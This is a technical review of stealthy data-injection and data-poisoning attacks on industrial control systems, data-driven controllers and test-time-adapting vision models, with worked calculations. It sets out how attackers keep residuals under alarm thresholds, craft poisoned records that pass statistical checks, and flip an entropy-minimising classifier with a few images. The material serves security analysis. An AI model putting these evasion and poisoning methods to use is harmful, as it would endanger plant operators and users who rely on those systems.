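Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, pointed out that the usual measure, detection rate, can't distinguish between alarms if the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate is then zero for every alarm. They proposed comparing alarms by how far an undetected attacker can push the plant per unit of time, for a given average time between false alarms.

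On this measure, CUSUM did better than the one-reading test in a water-treatment testbed, in data from a working American water facility and in simulations of a power grid. Most earlier work on attack detection had used tests without memory. CUSUM did better because an attacker can add a residual of τ at every step against the one-reading test, but against CUSUM can add τ only once and is then limited to δ per step. The one-reading test did better only in the grid simulation, at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

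In one testbed experiment, the attacker made the reported water level in a tank rise more slowly than the real one, so that the tank would overflow before the controller closed the inlet. When undetected attacks lasted 40 minutes on average, the one-reading test prevented a spill only at thresholds that caused many false alarms, while CUSUM prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

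The quality of the model also mattered. In another experiment the attacker tried to push the water's pH below 5, which would damage the plant's filters. This took less than three minutes with CUSUM and a linear model, and more than five with the best nonlinear model. But no model prevented it if the attacker had enough time, because limiting each residual only slows the attack. Urbina and colleagues also found that a model linking several correlated sensors reduces what an attacker who controls only one of them can do undetected.

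### Stealth against every possible detector

Holding a residual at exactly 2.57 fools the chi-square test, but anyone who plotted the residuals would see a flat line where there should be noise. To say how much damage is possible whatever test the defender uses, theorists measure how different the attacked signals are from normal ones. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For signals with probability density p under attack and q in normal operation, it is

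D(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q)

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that catches it with at least some fixed probability can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than e^(−εk) as the number of readings k grows. They proved that every ε-stealthy attack satisfies

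D(attacked readings ‖ normal readings) / k ≤ ε

in the limit of large k. The converse holds too if the attacked readings are ergodic, meaning that their long-run averages settle down. With ε = 0.01, a defender who waits for 100 readings can't gain much, since e⁻¹ is about 0.37. After 1,000 readings the corresponding factor is about 0.00005. An ε-stealthy attacker is therefore hidden only for a time, and ε sets how long.

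They also proved how much damage such an attacker can do. The attacker in their setting replaces the control signals sent to a linear machine with Gaussian noise, and the damage is the extra squared error in the controller's prediction of the output. For a machine with one output, in units of the normal residual variance, this extra error is at most v − 1, where v is the larger solution of

v = 2ε + 1 + log v

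| ε | Largest extra squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 2% of the normal residual variance |
| 0.01 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 1 | 351% |

At ε = 0 the attacker can do no damage by this measure. For small ε the damage grows roughly as 2√ε, so an attacker who becomes a hundred times harder to detect can still do about a tenth of the damage. For large ε the damage grows in proportion to ε. The bound is exact for a broad class of machines called "right-invertible", which roughly means that their inputs can produce any desired output. The attacker needs to know the machine's model and the intended control signal, but not the machine's state.

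### When no detector can help

That last result is reassuring, but it depends on the sensors being honest. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, studied an attacker who controls the sensors instead, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They proved that such an attacker can cause arbitrarily large deviations while remaining arbitrarily hard to detect, if two conditions hold:

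- **The machine under control is stable in a strong sense.** Two copies of the whole loop that start in different states and experience the same disturbances must converge exponentially, so that the loop forgets where it started.
- **The machine without its controller is unstable.** Two copies that start almost together and receive the same inputs can end up arbitrarily far apart.

Both are common in practice, since instability is often the reason for having a controller. The attacker replaces the sensor readings with those of a fictitious machine that started in a very slightly different state. The controller steers this fictitious machine back to normal, and because the effect of the starting state fades under feedback, the reported signals soon become nearly identical to those of a healthy system. The real machine receives control signals computed for the fictitious one, so the initial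 difference between them grows. If differences grow by 10% per step, one that starts at a thousandth of the noise level reaches the noise level after 73 steps and a thousand times that level after 145.

Their definition of stealth is stricter than that of Bai and colleagues. At every moment, no detector's probability of catching the attack may exceed its probability of a false alarm by more than ε, so waiting longer doesn't help the defender. An attack meets this definition if the total divergence over all readings stays below log(1/(1 − ε²)). For ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.0001, whereas the definition of Bai and colleagues allows a total of about 10 after 1,000 readings.

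The main theorem assumes that the attacker controls all the sensors and knows the machine's dynamics, how its sensors respond to its state, the state itself and the control signal. An attacker who can only estimate the state faces extra conditions, and the accuracy of the estimates limits how stealthy the attack can be. In *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022), the attacker of a linear machine needs to know only the two matrices that describe its dynamics and its sensors, and may not need to compromise every sensor. The proof also relies on noise, because in a perfectly noiseless system any alteration to the readings would in principle be detectable.

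The 2022 paper includes a simulation of an inverted pendulum with a chi-square alarm on the residuals. Under attack, the pendulum left its safe range and fell over, while the distribution of the residuals stayed the same.

The two sets of theorems don't conflict, because they assume different attacks. If the attacker falsifies the control signals but not the sensor readings, damage to the machine shows up in the readings. If the attacker controls every sensor, the defender has no true readings to compare with the model, and a better test can't provide them. One sensor the attacker can't reach may help more than any improvement to the alarm, provided it responds to the unstable part of the machine.

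### When the model comes from the same data

The results so far assume that the defender has a correct model of the machine. An engineer who learns the model from data needs to know whether those data are genuine before using them to judge other data. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved that the engineer can't determine this from the data alone. In their setting, an engineer designs a controller from records of a machine's inputs and outputs. The input records and some of the output records are in protected storage, and the attacker can rewrite the rest.

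Their proof constructs two machines that leave the same records. The first has two sensors that read y₁ and y₂, and nobody tampers with it. The second is identical except that its second sensor reads y₂ + y₁, and an attacker subtracts y₁ from that sensor's records. The engineer receives the same records from both machines, so any detector must produce the same result for both. This resembles Tsakalis's argument, in which a disturbance makes one machine look exactly like another. Knowing that at most one sensor's records are false doesn't help. With a known model, an engineer could use redundant sensors to find the bad one, but here the relationship between the sensors also has to be learned.

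The machines consistent with all the records are therefore the same as those consistent with the protected records alone, so the unprotected records can't improve any worst-case guarantee. If an unprotected output has a safety limit, the records also can't rule out a machine that violates it. An engineer who assumes more, such as a long stretch of records free of tampering, may still be able to detect the attack.

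Shinohara and colleagues also propose a remedy called Secure DeePC. DeePC, or data-enabled predictive control, plans control actions directly from recorded trajectories, without first fitting a model. The secure version starts with only the protected records and adds a small random signal to its inputs until they are persistently exciting. It then uses live measurements to learn how the unprotected outputs depend on the protected ones and the inputs, reconstructs the original records and identifies the false entries. After that, it can use all the outputs. The method works for a noiseless linear machine whose protected outputs reveal its full state, but only if the live measurements are genuine.

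Crude poisoning might still be detectable if it makes the data fit every reasonable model badly. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examines a score that measures this fit. The score is the smallest total squared residual, scaled by the noise covariance, among all the models the designer thinks possible. The attacker alters the measurements as they arrive, by applying a matrix and adding an offset, without knowing later measurements.

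They worked out exactly which alterations of this form leave the score unchanged on all possible data. The attacker must use the same matrix at every step and add no offset. The matrix must preserve the noise covariance, so it is a rotation or reflection once the noise is rescaled to be equal in all directions. It must also turn each model the designer considers possible into another such model. The simplest example reverses the sign of every measurement. The data are then fully consistent with a machine whose inputs push in the opposite direction, so a standard optimal controller designed from them would push the wrong way.

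In a simulated vehicle suspension, they measured the damage by the spectral radius of the controlled system, which must be below 1 for stability.

| Data used to design the controller | Spectral radius | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.924 | – |
| Altered by random noise | 0.948 | 60,200 |
| Altered by an earlier optimised attack | 1.234 | 22,100 |
| Altered by the score-preserving attack | 2.674 | Practically zero |

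The alterations in the last three rows were all large and of broadly similar size. When Tsuboi and colleagues made their attack stay closer to the original data, it stopped destabilising the system. A check on something other than the score might therefore catch the destabilising attack. The theorem also assumes that the designer has no prior knowledge of the inputs' effect. A designer who knows which way an actuator pushes could rule out the sign reversal immediately. The attacker also has to choose the matrix using data already in hand, so harm on unseen data isn't certain, although the score is certain to stay the same.

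### From fixed models to self-tuning loops

In these theorems and experiments, either the alarm's model is fixed or the attacker corrupts data before the controller starts running. A self-tuning controller under attack differs because it computes its residuals from a model that the false readings are changing.

The theorem of Khazraei and Pajic comes closest to covering self-tuning controllers. It allows a controller with any internal memory, which could include parameter estimates. But it requires the effect of the whole loop's starting state to decay exponentially, which may not happen in a self-tuning loop without persistent excitation, because the estimates can drift. Where the condition holds, the attack would leave the estimates almost unchanged while the real machine goes out of control, because the false readings look like those of a healthy machine. The attack targets the machine's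 behaviour, so the theorem gives little indication of how many false readings it would take to move the estimates.

Suppose the one-parameter estimator has φ = 1 and λ = 0.99, so that its gain is 0.01. If an alarm with a fixed model limits the residual to 1, neither the false part of each reading nor the error in the estimate can stay above 1. If the alarm uses the current estimate instead, the attacker can report a value 1 above the current prediction. This raises the estimate and the next prediction by 0.01, so the attacker can add another 0.01 to the false part of the next reading. The residual is 1 at every step, but the estimate rises by 1 every 100 readings, without limit. Under the chi-square test, which limits the residual to 2.58, the same rise takes 39 readings.

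The attacker doesn't need to know the current estimate. Suppose the false part grows by 0.001 per reading on top of the noise. The estimate lags behind it, so the average residual settles at 0.1. This raises the chi-square test's alarm rate from 1% to 1.04%. After 10,000 readings, the estimate is wrong by about ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and the test has given about four more alarms than the 100 expected without an attack.

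A long-memory test on the signed residuals would easily detect this, because they add up to about 1,000, far more than chance would produce. But each residual moves the estimate by 0.01 times its size, so their sum is 100 times the distance the estimate has moved. The test therefore detects parameter change, and it would also raise an alarm if the machine had worn by the same amount. Nobody can distinguish false data from real wear using these readings alone, for the same reason that Shinohara and colleagues couldn't identify poisoned records.

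If the attacker keeps the false signal constant, the residual that the alarm monitors shrinks as the damage accumulates. A constant false signal of 1 produces a residual of 1 at the first reading but only 0.37 after 100 readings, because the estimate has absorbed the rest. Similarly, in the earlier drift example, the measured output shrank as the loop approached instability.

This arithmetic covers one parameter with steady excitation and no feedback through the machine, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. One possible remedy is to compute the residuals from a frozen copy of the original model. In the example with the growing false signal, the frozen copy's residuals would average 3 after 3,000 readings, and the chi-square test would then raise an alarm at most readings. But every legitimate adaptation would also set off the alarm, so someone would need an independent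 way to check whether the machine had changed. Monitoring an adapting vision model involves the same choice between the original model and the adapted one as the reference.

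## Simulated attacks on controllers that learn from data

Most simulated poisoning attacks target controllers that learn only once. An engineer records how a machine behaves, the attacker alters the records, and the engineer then uses them to design a controller that stays fixed. Few papers simulate attacks on a self-tuning loop while it runs. Apart from one quadrotor, the simulated machines are linear and have at most four states.

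### A self-tuning loop with a poisoned database

*Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)* (Chekan and Langbort, 2020) is the closest match to online self-tuning. The controlled system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, with A and B unknown. The controller is designed to minimise a cost that adds up the squared state and squared control effort. Its regret is the total extra cost relative to a controller given A and B.

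The controller uses an algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published in 2011. It fits A and B by least squares, builds a confidence set around the estimate, picks the model in that set with the lowest expected cost, and applies the best control law for that model. Without an attack, regret after T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average extra cost per step approaches zero.

The controller stores each state in a database for later learning, and the attacker may change any past state there by up to a fixed amount Λ. The attacker can't touch the sensors or actuators, so the controller always receives the correct current state. This estimator has no forgetting factor, but its estimates don't become harder to shift as data accumulates, because the attacker can change old records as well as recent ones.

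Chekan and Langbort simulated a machine with one state, x(t+1) = 0.001x(t) + 0.001u(t) + noise, for 8,000 steps and 50 runs. They don't state the size of the attack. The estimates gradually moved away from the true values, and regret appeared to grow in proportion to time, so the controller kept performing worse than the optimal one. The loop was unlikely to become unstable, though, because the machine keeps only 0.1% of its state from one step to the next and hardly responds to its input. It would take a gain of about 1,000 to destabilise it. The regret must therefore have come almost entirely from wasted control effort.

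The remedy is to widen the confidence set by the largest distortion that an attack of size Λ could cause. The designer has to know Λ but not the attack itself. In the simulation, the modified controller kept its estimates close to the true values and had lower regret than the original.

The theory behind the remedy is weaker than this result suggests. Chekan and Langbort describe the guaranteed regret as linear in one place and sub-linear in another, but their explicit bound supports neither. The allowance for the attack grows in proportion to Λt, and substituting it into the regret bound gives growth of at least T^1.5. The simulation was also an easy test. The machine with the lowest achievable loss is one with A = 0, where doing nothing is optimal, and the true machine is almost exactly that. A controller that picks the model with the lowest achievable loss from a very wide set would therefore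 do well here even if it learned nothing from the data.

### Choosing the worst change to a data set

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) treats poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the engineer looks for the controller that best fits the recorded data. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the change to the data, within a size limit, that makes the resulting controller perform worst. The attacker sees the data and knows the design method, but doesn't know the machine being controlled. The outer problem is non-convex, so the paper's algorithm finds a locally worst change, and a more damaging one may exist.

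Russo and Proutiere applied this to virtual reference feedback tuning, a method that fits the controller's parameters directly by least squares so that the loop imitates a chosen reference model. The machine was a flexible transmission, a standard benchmark, and the engineer had 512 samples to fit six parameters. In one scenario the engineer recorded the machine's response to a single pulse, and in the other its response to random noise, which is persistently exciting. The attacker could change every sample, but they limited the overall change to a percentage of the signal's size.

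| Change to inputs | Change to outputs | Unstable loops, pulse | Unstable loops, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.78% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.56% | 88.9% |

Random changes of 20% to the inputs did little harm, so the damage depended on how the attacker chose the changes, not just on their size. Changing the outputs alone almost never destabilised the loop. Russo and Proutiere conclude that engineers should strictly check the integrity of the input records.

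Oddly, giving the attacker more freedom over the outputs reduced the share of unstable loops from 47.1% to 1.56% in the pulse column. The attack maximised the engineer's fitting error rather than instability, and in this scenario a larger error did not make more loops unstable.

The difference between the columns is harder to explain. Persistently exciting data should protect an estimator, but it led to far more unstable loops when the attacker could change both signals substantially. Part of the reason may be that the random input had more energy than the pulse, so the same percentage allowed a larger change. The experiment therefore doesn't show how excitation affects stability when the size of the change is fixed.

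Russo and Proutiere also derived a bound on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters, which shrinks as the data become more exciting. The bound holds when the attacker changes only the inputs. For changes to the outputs, the proof relies on the assumption that altered data never contain less information than the originals, which is false in general. In this method the fitted parameters scale inversely with the recorded outputs, so an attacker who divides every recorded output by ten makes the controller's gains ten times too large.

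The second simulated attack was on a method that computes an optimal controller directly from data. The machine was a chemical batch reactor with four states and two inputs, and the attacker could change each input record by up to a fixed amount. Smaller changes could destabilise the loop when the engineer had 50 samples than when there were 15, because more data gave the attacker more numbers to alter. In preliminary runs, changes of at most 0.001 to the output records also destabilised the loop. For the transmission, by contrast, changing only the outputs was almost harmless, so the weak point depends on the design method and the machine.

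### Making the data look uninformative

The attacker's ability to reduce the information in the data is central to Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*. With one parameter, the error of a least-squares fit to poisoned data is

error = Σ φ̃(t)w̃(t) / Σ φ̃(t)²

where φ̃ is the regressor as recorded, and w̃ is the genuine noise plus whatever the falsification adds to it. The attacker can raise the error by making w̃ larger or by making the denominator smaller. The denominator measures exploration, meaning how much the machine appears to have moved during the experiment. Russo argues that an effective attack has to lower the apparent exploration, especially in the direction of the true parameters. Part of the argument is informal, but in simulations the error did tend to line up with the original estimate when the attack had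 a large effect.

In the earlier calculations, an attacker had to wait for poor excitation, but one who can rewrite the regressors can create it in the records of a well-run experiment.

Russo's simplest example has one state, x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5u(t) + noise. The attacker replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution, which no test of the inputs alone can detect. The new numbers are unrelated to the machine's behaviour, so the estimate of the input's effect tends to zero instead of 0.5. After 1,000 samples, the estimate would typically be about 0.035 in size, positive or negative. A controller that divides by it would use a gain about 14 times too large, and the loop would be unstable.

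A standard F-test, which measures how much the inputs help predict the next state, detects the attack. With 1,000 samples, the F-statistic was 233 for clean data and 0.15 for poisoned data. With only 15 samples, it was 7.35 for clean data and 0.45 for poisoned data.

An attacker who simply maximises the residuals is also easy to catch. Russo tested this on a four-state machine with 200 samples. A test on the size of the residuals detected the attack even when the changes to the data were small, so keeping the changes small is not enough to hide an attack.

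Russo then added the tests to the attacker's problem. The new attack maximises the error in the estimates while keeping five kinds of quantity within 5% of their clean values:

- the recorded states
- the recorded inputs
- the total squared residual
- the F-statistic
- the correlations between residuals up to 25 steps apart

With 500 samples from the same four-state machine, the attacker could choose 2,504 numbers. The average error, measured by matrix norm, was about 2 in A and 0.15 in B, and the statistical tests detected nothing unusual. Like the score-preserving attack of Tsuboi and colleagues, this one works because the attacker knows which statistics the defender will check. The attacker also needs the whole record in advance, and Russo leaves attacks on streaming data to future research.

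### False readings during operation

*Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on data as they arrive, but the controller doesn't learn from those data. It is a DeePC-type predictive controller that uses a fixed library of old recordings and infers the machine's state from the last six measurements. The attacker, who knows every setting of the controller, leaves the library unchanged and alters the recent output measurements by up to a set fraction of their overall size.

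The two test systems were a pair of masses joined by springs and a nonlinear quadrotor in a physics simulator. The quadrotor had to fly in a circle while the attacker tried to push it steadily to one side. The attacker's crafted readings caused more than ten times the tracking error that random ones did. The spring-and-mass system was less sensitive.

The false readings leave the controller's memory after six steps and do not change what it has learned. In the terms used for vision models, the attack resembles an adversarial example more than poisoning, although Yu and colleagues call it poisoning. It is evidence that a data-driven controller can react badly to a few crafted readings, but it does not show how readings accumulate in an estimate.

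Anand (2025), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Data injection Attacks against Data-Driven Control*, examined false readings sent while the engineer is still collecting data. The attacker knows the machine's dynamics, sees the inputs and replaces every sensor reading. The method works backwards:

1. Choose a controller that would make the real machine unstable.
2. Invent a fictitious machine that this same controller would stabilise.
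3. Report the fictitious machine's response to the engineer's inputs.

An engineer who uses these data to look for a stabilising controller may then get the one the attacker chose. This isn't guaranteed, because many controllers stabilise the fictitious machine and the attacker can't control which one the engineer's software returns. In the simulation, with a three-state machine and 16 samples, the software returned exactly the controller the attacker wanted. After the controller starts running, the attacker can keep reporting the fictitious machine's behaviour, as in the attack of Khazraei and Pajic. Anand didn't include a detector and treated the attack as stealthy if the fake readings stayed bounded.

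Anand also considers a much simpler attack, in which the attacker adds the same constant c to every reading during learning. This worsens the performance of a linear-quadratic controller, but a larger constant doesn't always do more damage. An ordinary least-squares fit, which is a different method from Anand's, shows how that can happen. Suppose the machine is x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), the inputs are random with a mean of zero, and the state has variance s². Over a long record, the estimate of b stays correct and the estimate of a becomes

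â = a + (1 − a)·c²/(s² + c²)

As c grows, â approaches 1, because large constant readings look like those of a machine whose state never changes. If the true a is −0.5, raising c from 10s to 100s moves the estimate by less than 0.02.

Even small values of c can do serious damage. A controller that tries to cancel the predicted output multiplies the real output by a − â at each step. With a = −0.5, the loop becomes unstable once c exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations of the state. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the machine or time the attack, but has to shift every reading.

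### Destabilising every controller in a class

The attackers described so far either know something about the machine or the design method, or have no guarantee of success. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that an attacker can succeed without this knowledge. Their attacker has the recorded inputs and states of a noiseless linear machine and rewrites only the states. The engineer may use any method that produces a linear state-feedback controller, u = Kx, which stabilises the machine described by the poisoned data.

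The attack makes the data look as if they came from a machine with A + δI in place of A. With one state, the engineer chooses k so that a + δ + bk lies between −1 and 1, which makes the apparent loop stable. If δ = −2, the real value, a + bk, is 2 higher and lies between 1 and 3, so the real loop is unstable whatever k the engineer chose. With several states, the same shift applies to every eigenvalue of the loop, and all of them lie outside the stable region if |δ| ≥ 2. For smaller shifts, Digge and colleagues proved that some controller always stabilises both machines, so the attacker can no longer be certain of success.

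In a test with δ = −2 and 15 samples from the batch reactor that Russo and Proutiere had used, the design software reported a stable loop, while the real loop was unstable in every direction. The result held with moderate measurement noise, though more noise required a larger shift.

Digge and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because the false records form a valid trajectory of a linear machine. Such records would pass a test on the residuals, but they would probably stand out on a plot because the false trajectory grows exponentially. For this reactor, the fastest part changes sign at every sample and grows by about 58% each time, or nearly a thousandfold over 15 samples. An engineer who knows roughly how the reactor behaves, or the range of its sensors, would have good reason to reject the data.

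The two attacks on the reactor suggest that an attacker who knows the controller's design method can succeed with smaller changes. When Russo and Proutiere's attacker knew the method, changes of 0.001 were enough in preliminary runs. Digge and colleagues' attacker doesn't know it and has to defeat every possible controller, which takes a conspicuously large change. The same pattern probably holds for intermediate levels of knowledge, but neither paper tested them.

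### What the simulations add to the proofs

The proofs show that harmful false data exist. In the simulations, an attacker can compute such data, sometimes in seconds and sometimes with a simple formula, and the data do far more harm than random errors of similar size. Testing a controller only against random noise therefore shows little about how well it resists an attack.

The simulations show almost nothing about how many false readings an attack needs. Russo and Proutiere's formulation limits the share of records that the attacker may change, but in their simulations the attacker could change all of them. The attackers in the other papers could also change every record or reading of the kind they had access to. None of the papers varied a forgetting factor, so the predicted effect of the adaptation rate on the number needed remains untested in controllers.

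The results also complicate the prediction about excitation. Informative data limit how far a given false measurement moves an estimate only if the attacker can't also falsify the regressors. An attacker who controls sensors usually can, because the regressors include past outputs. The total amount of genuine information in an experiment may therefore matter less than the amount the attacker can't falsify, which is also the premise of Secure DeePC.

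Chekan and Langbort raised the question of how feedback affects poisoning, which can't be studied with a fixed controller. Feedback might make poisoning worse, because a wrong estimate leads to wrong control actions, or it might help, because the controller keeps receiving new measurements and could correct the effects of a limited attack. They observed only the first possibility because their simulated attacker never stops.

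## Calculations for vision models: what carries over to gradient updates and what does not

The controller simulations did not establish how many false inputs an attack needs. For vision models, arithmetic on the published update rules gives part of the answer. Unless a paper is named, the results below are original calculations from those rules, made without running a network. They are better at predicting how the number of false inputs should change with the settings than at predicting the number itself.

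### Running averages

In DUA's running averages, the k-th image has the weight

w(k) = 0.1·0.94ᵏ + 0.005

After n images, the original training value still makes up (1 − w(1))·(1 − w(2))·…·(1 − w(n)) of the running mean, and the images make up the rest. The weight is 0.099 for the first image and 0.059 for the tenth. The product of the first ten factors is 0.447, so the first ten images make up about 55% of the running mean. If an attacker supplies all ten, each with a feature mean that is off by d, the running mean is off by 0.55d.

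After a long warm-up the weight is 0.005, and ten images determine only 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%.

| | Attack on a fresh model | Attack after a long warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the statistic from ten poisoned images | 55% | 4.9% |
| Share left after 90 honest images | 15% | 3.1% |
| Honest images needed to halve the share | About 19 | About 138 |
| Poisoned images needed to determine half the statistic | 9 | 139 |

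An early attack shifts the statistic eleven times as far. The shift also fades faster at first, because the clean images that follow still get large weights, but halving it a second time takes nearly 90 more images.

DUA's weights follow a fixed schedule, so a long run of near-identical images doesn't cause wind-up. But restarting the schedule raises the weights. If an operator resets DUA to the published model and also restarts the schedule, the next ten images again determine 55% of the statistic.

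Mirza and colleagues tested whether image order matters by adapting to CIFAR-10-C in 300 random orders. The standard deviation of the error was 0.4 percentage points after five images and 0.09 after 100, so order hardly mattered. But none of the images had been chosen to shift the statistics, so the result may not hold for images that an attacker has chosen for that purpose.

If poisoned images make up a constant share ν of a long stream, they also determine a share ν of the statistic on average, whatever the weight. The long-run shift is therefore νd, and a larger weight only makes the statistic reach it sooner. DUA accepts every image, so only the range of possible pixel values limits d.

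Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that flags any web request further than a radius r from the mean of earlier requests and updates that mean with the requests it accepts. The best attack places each request at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the attacker's goal. Each request moves the mean and the accepted region with it, so the next request can go a little further.

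Suppose the detector has already learned from n requests. If it remembers everything, i false requests move the mean by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If its memory has a fixed size of n, they can move it by i/n radii. With n = 200, which matches DUA's final weight of 0.005, a shift of three radii takes at least 3,817 false requests with unlimited memory and only 600 with fixed memory. The earlier self-tuning example, in which the alarm used the current estimate as its reference, showed the same unlimited drift. In a test on recorded web traffic with a memory of 250 requests, attacks of 20 types got through after the attacker sent false requests numbering at most 35% of the memory size.

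Those attackers controlled all the new traffic. Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker who controls only a fraction ν of it can never cause an average displacement of more than ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts, provided that the rest of the traffic is legitimate and the detector keeps accepting it. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.053 radii on average, and a shift of one radius takes half the traffic.

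Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, computed limits on the damage from attackers who watch the learner and react to it. One of their cases is a running average with a fixed weight, nearly the same as a warmed-up DUA, in which false inputs must lie within a fixed distance of the true mean. An attacker who always pushes the same way shifts this average by ν times that distance. At ν = 0.05 this shift almost equals Kloft and Laskov's cap, but at ν = 0.9 it is 0.9 times the distance, while their cap is 9 times. A fixed reference therefore limits the damage much more when the attacker supplies most of the data.

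Bose and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the inputs poisoned. Every attack they tried did less damage than the certified bound. The certificates apply only to mean estimation and linear classifiers, and they bound average damage over an unlimited run. They don't bound the damage during the first ten images, when DUA is easiest to move.

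### Gradient steps

Tent and online TTT change parameters by gradient descent. For a batch of B images, the basic update is

θ(new) = θ − (η/B)·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient from image i. If no image's gradient is longer than G, a single image moves the parameters by at most ηG/B. To move them a distance D by their own gradients, an attacker's images must therefore number at least

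n = DB/(ηG)

If D/(ηG) is 10, the attacker needs at least 10 images when B = 1 and 2,000 when B = 200. TTT and DUA process images one at a time, as Cong and colleagues note, so a single image determines each update.

The bound depends on the ratio η/B, so small batches aren't dangerous in themselves, and operators often change the two together. Wang and colleagues lowered Tent's learning rate by the same factor whenever they lowered its batch size. They used η = 0.00025 with 64 images on ImageNet and η = 0.001 with 128 on the smaller datasets, so the ratio was only twice as large on the smaller datasets. If an operator cut the batch from 200 images to one and divided the learning rate by 200, the bound would stay the same.

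Batch normalisation weakens the bound. A poisoned image changes the mean and variance of its batch, which changes the gradients of every other image in it. In the worst case, one poisoned image redirects the whole step, and the minimum number of poisoned images falls from DB/(ηG) to D/(ηG). With the numbers above and B = 200, the minimum is between 10 and 2,000 images, and experiments are needed to find where real attacks fall in that range.

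The choice of optimiser matters too. Momentum carries part of each step over into later ones, and at the common setting of 0.9 it multiplies an image's total effect by ten. Adam, which Wang and colleagues used everywhere except ImageNet, divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. This produces something very like estimator wind-up. With Adam's usual settings, the total movement from one gradient of size g is about

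η·g/√(s² + 0.001g²)

where s is the typical size of earlier gradients. If s = g, the parameter moves by η. After 5,000 batches with almost no gradient, s² has fallen to 0.0067g², and the same gradient moves the parameter about 11 times as far. The limit is about 32 times. A long run of confident predictions would cause such a quiet period, because they produce almost no entropy gradient. Benchmarks are too short to show it, since the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 fill only 79 batches of 128.

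The bound gives the fewest images an attack could need. Finding how close a real attacker can get to it is a control problem in which the attacker is the controller and the learner is the system being controlled. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) set it up this way in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker sees the learner's parameters and each arriving item, and may alter the item before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to minimize both the size of each alteration and the distance between the learner's parameters and a chosen target. It doesn't know future items, so it simulates them from past data, plans up to 100 steps ahead, makes only the first planned change and then plans again.

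In one simulation the learner was a clustering algorithm with two centres. Clean data would have brought the centres to −1 and 1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of each step separately | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The planning attacker made large changes at first and then small ones to hold the centres in place. The short-sighted attacker never made large enough changes at any one step to move the centres that far, and it also did little better than no attack on ten real datasets. Poisoning experiments that craft each image separately may therefore overstate how many images an attack needs. The comparison is loose, though, because this attacker can alter every item and is penalised for the size of the changes rather than their number.

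Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 9,900 times the largest one-step cost, multiplied by the error in the estimated distribution. The total cost can't exceed 100 times the largest one-step cost, so the bound is informative only if that error is below about 0.01. The simulations are better evidence that the attacker loses little by not knowing the future.

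### Learning from its own guesses

Entropy minimisation lacks the honest measurements that let least squares recover from false data. Take a model with two classes, A and B, whose output is a single number z (the logit). The probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the model predicts A when z is positive. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

and gradient descent goes down this slope, so each step changes z in proportion to +z·p(1 − p). A positive z becomes more positive and a negative z more negative, whether or not the prediction was right. The push is zero at z = 0, strongest at |z| = 1.54, where the model gives its preferred class a probability of 82%, and almost zero once the model is very confident.

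Now let z = θx + β, where x is a single feature of the image. Start from θ = β = 1, with a learning rate of 1 and one image per batch. The model then predicts class A for any x above −1. Clean images have x = 2 for class A and x = −2 for class B, and the model classifies both correctly. If the two classes alternate, θ grows and their values of z move further apart, which is the intended effect of Tent.

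The attacker sends copies of an image with x = −0.5. The model narrowly assigns the image to A, which may be the correct class. Each copy raises β and, because x is negative, lowers θ.

| Copies sent | θ | β | Prediction for x = −2 | After honest images resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B | Stays B |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.64 | A | Returns to B within seven images |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.86 | A | Stays A |
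| 11 | −0.002 | 3.00 | A | Stays A |

After 11 copies θ is negative, and the model predicts A for every x below about 1,600. The input bound gives a minimum of nine copies for a move of this length, so it is fairly tight here. But the attacker can stop after five, because the model then classifies the honest images of class B as A, and learning from them worsens the error and completes the attack.

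Unpoisoned images don't repair the damage. Once β is large, the model is more certain about one kind of image than the other, and the less certain kind changes θ more, which drives θ back towards zero whenever it begins to recover. The model would recognise class B again only after more than 80 images in a row with x = 2.

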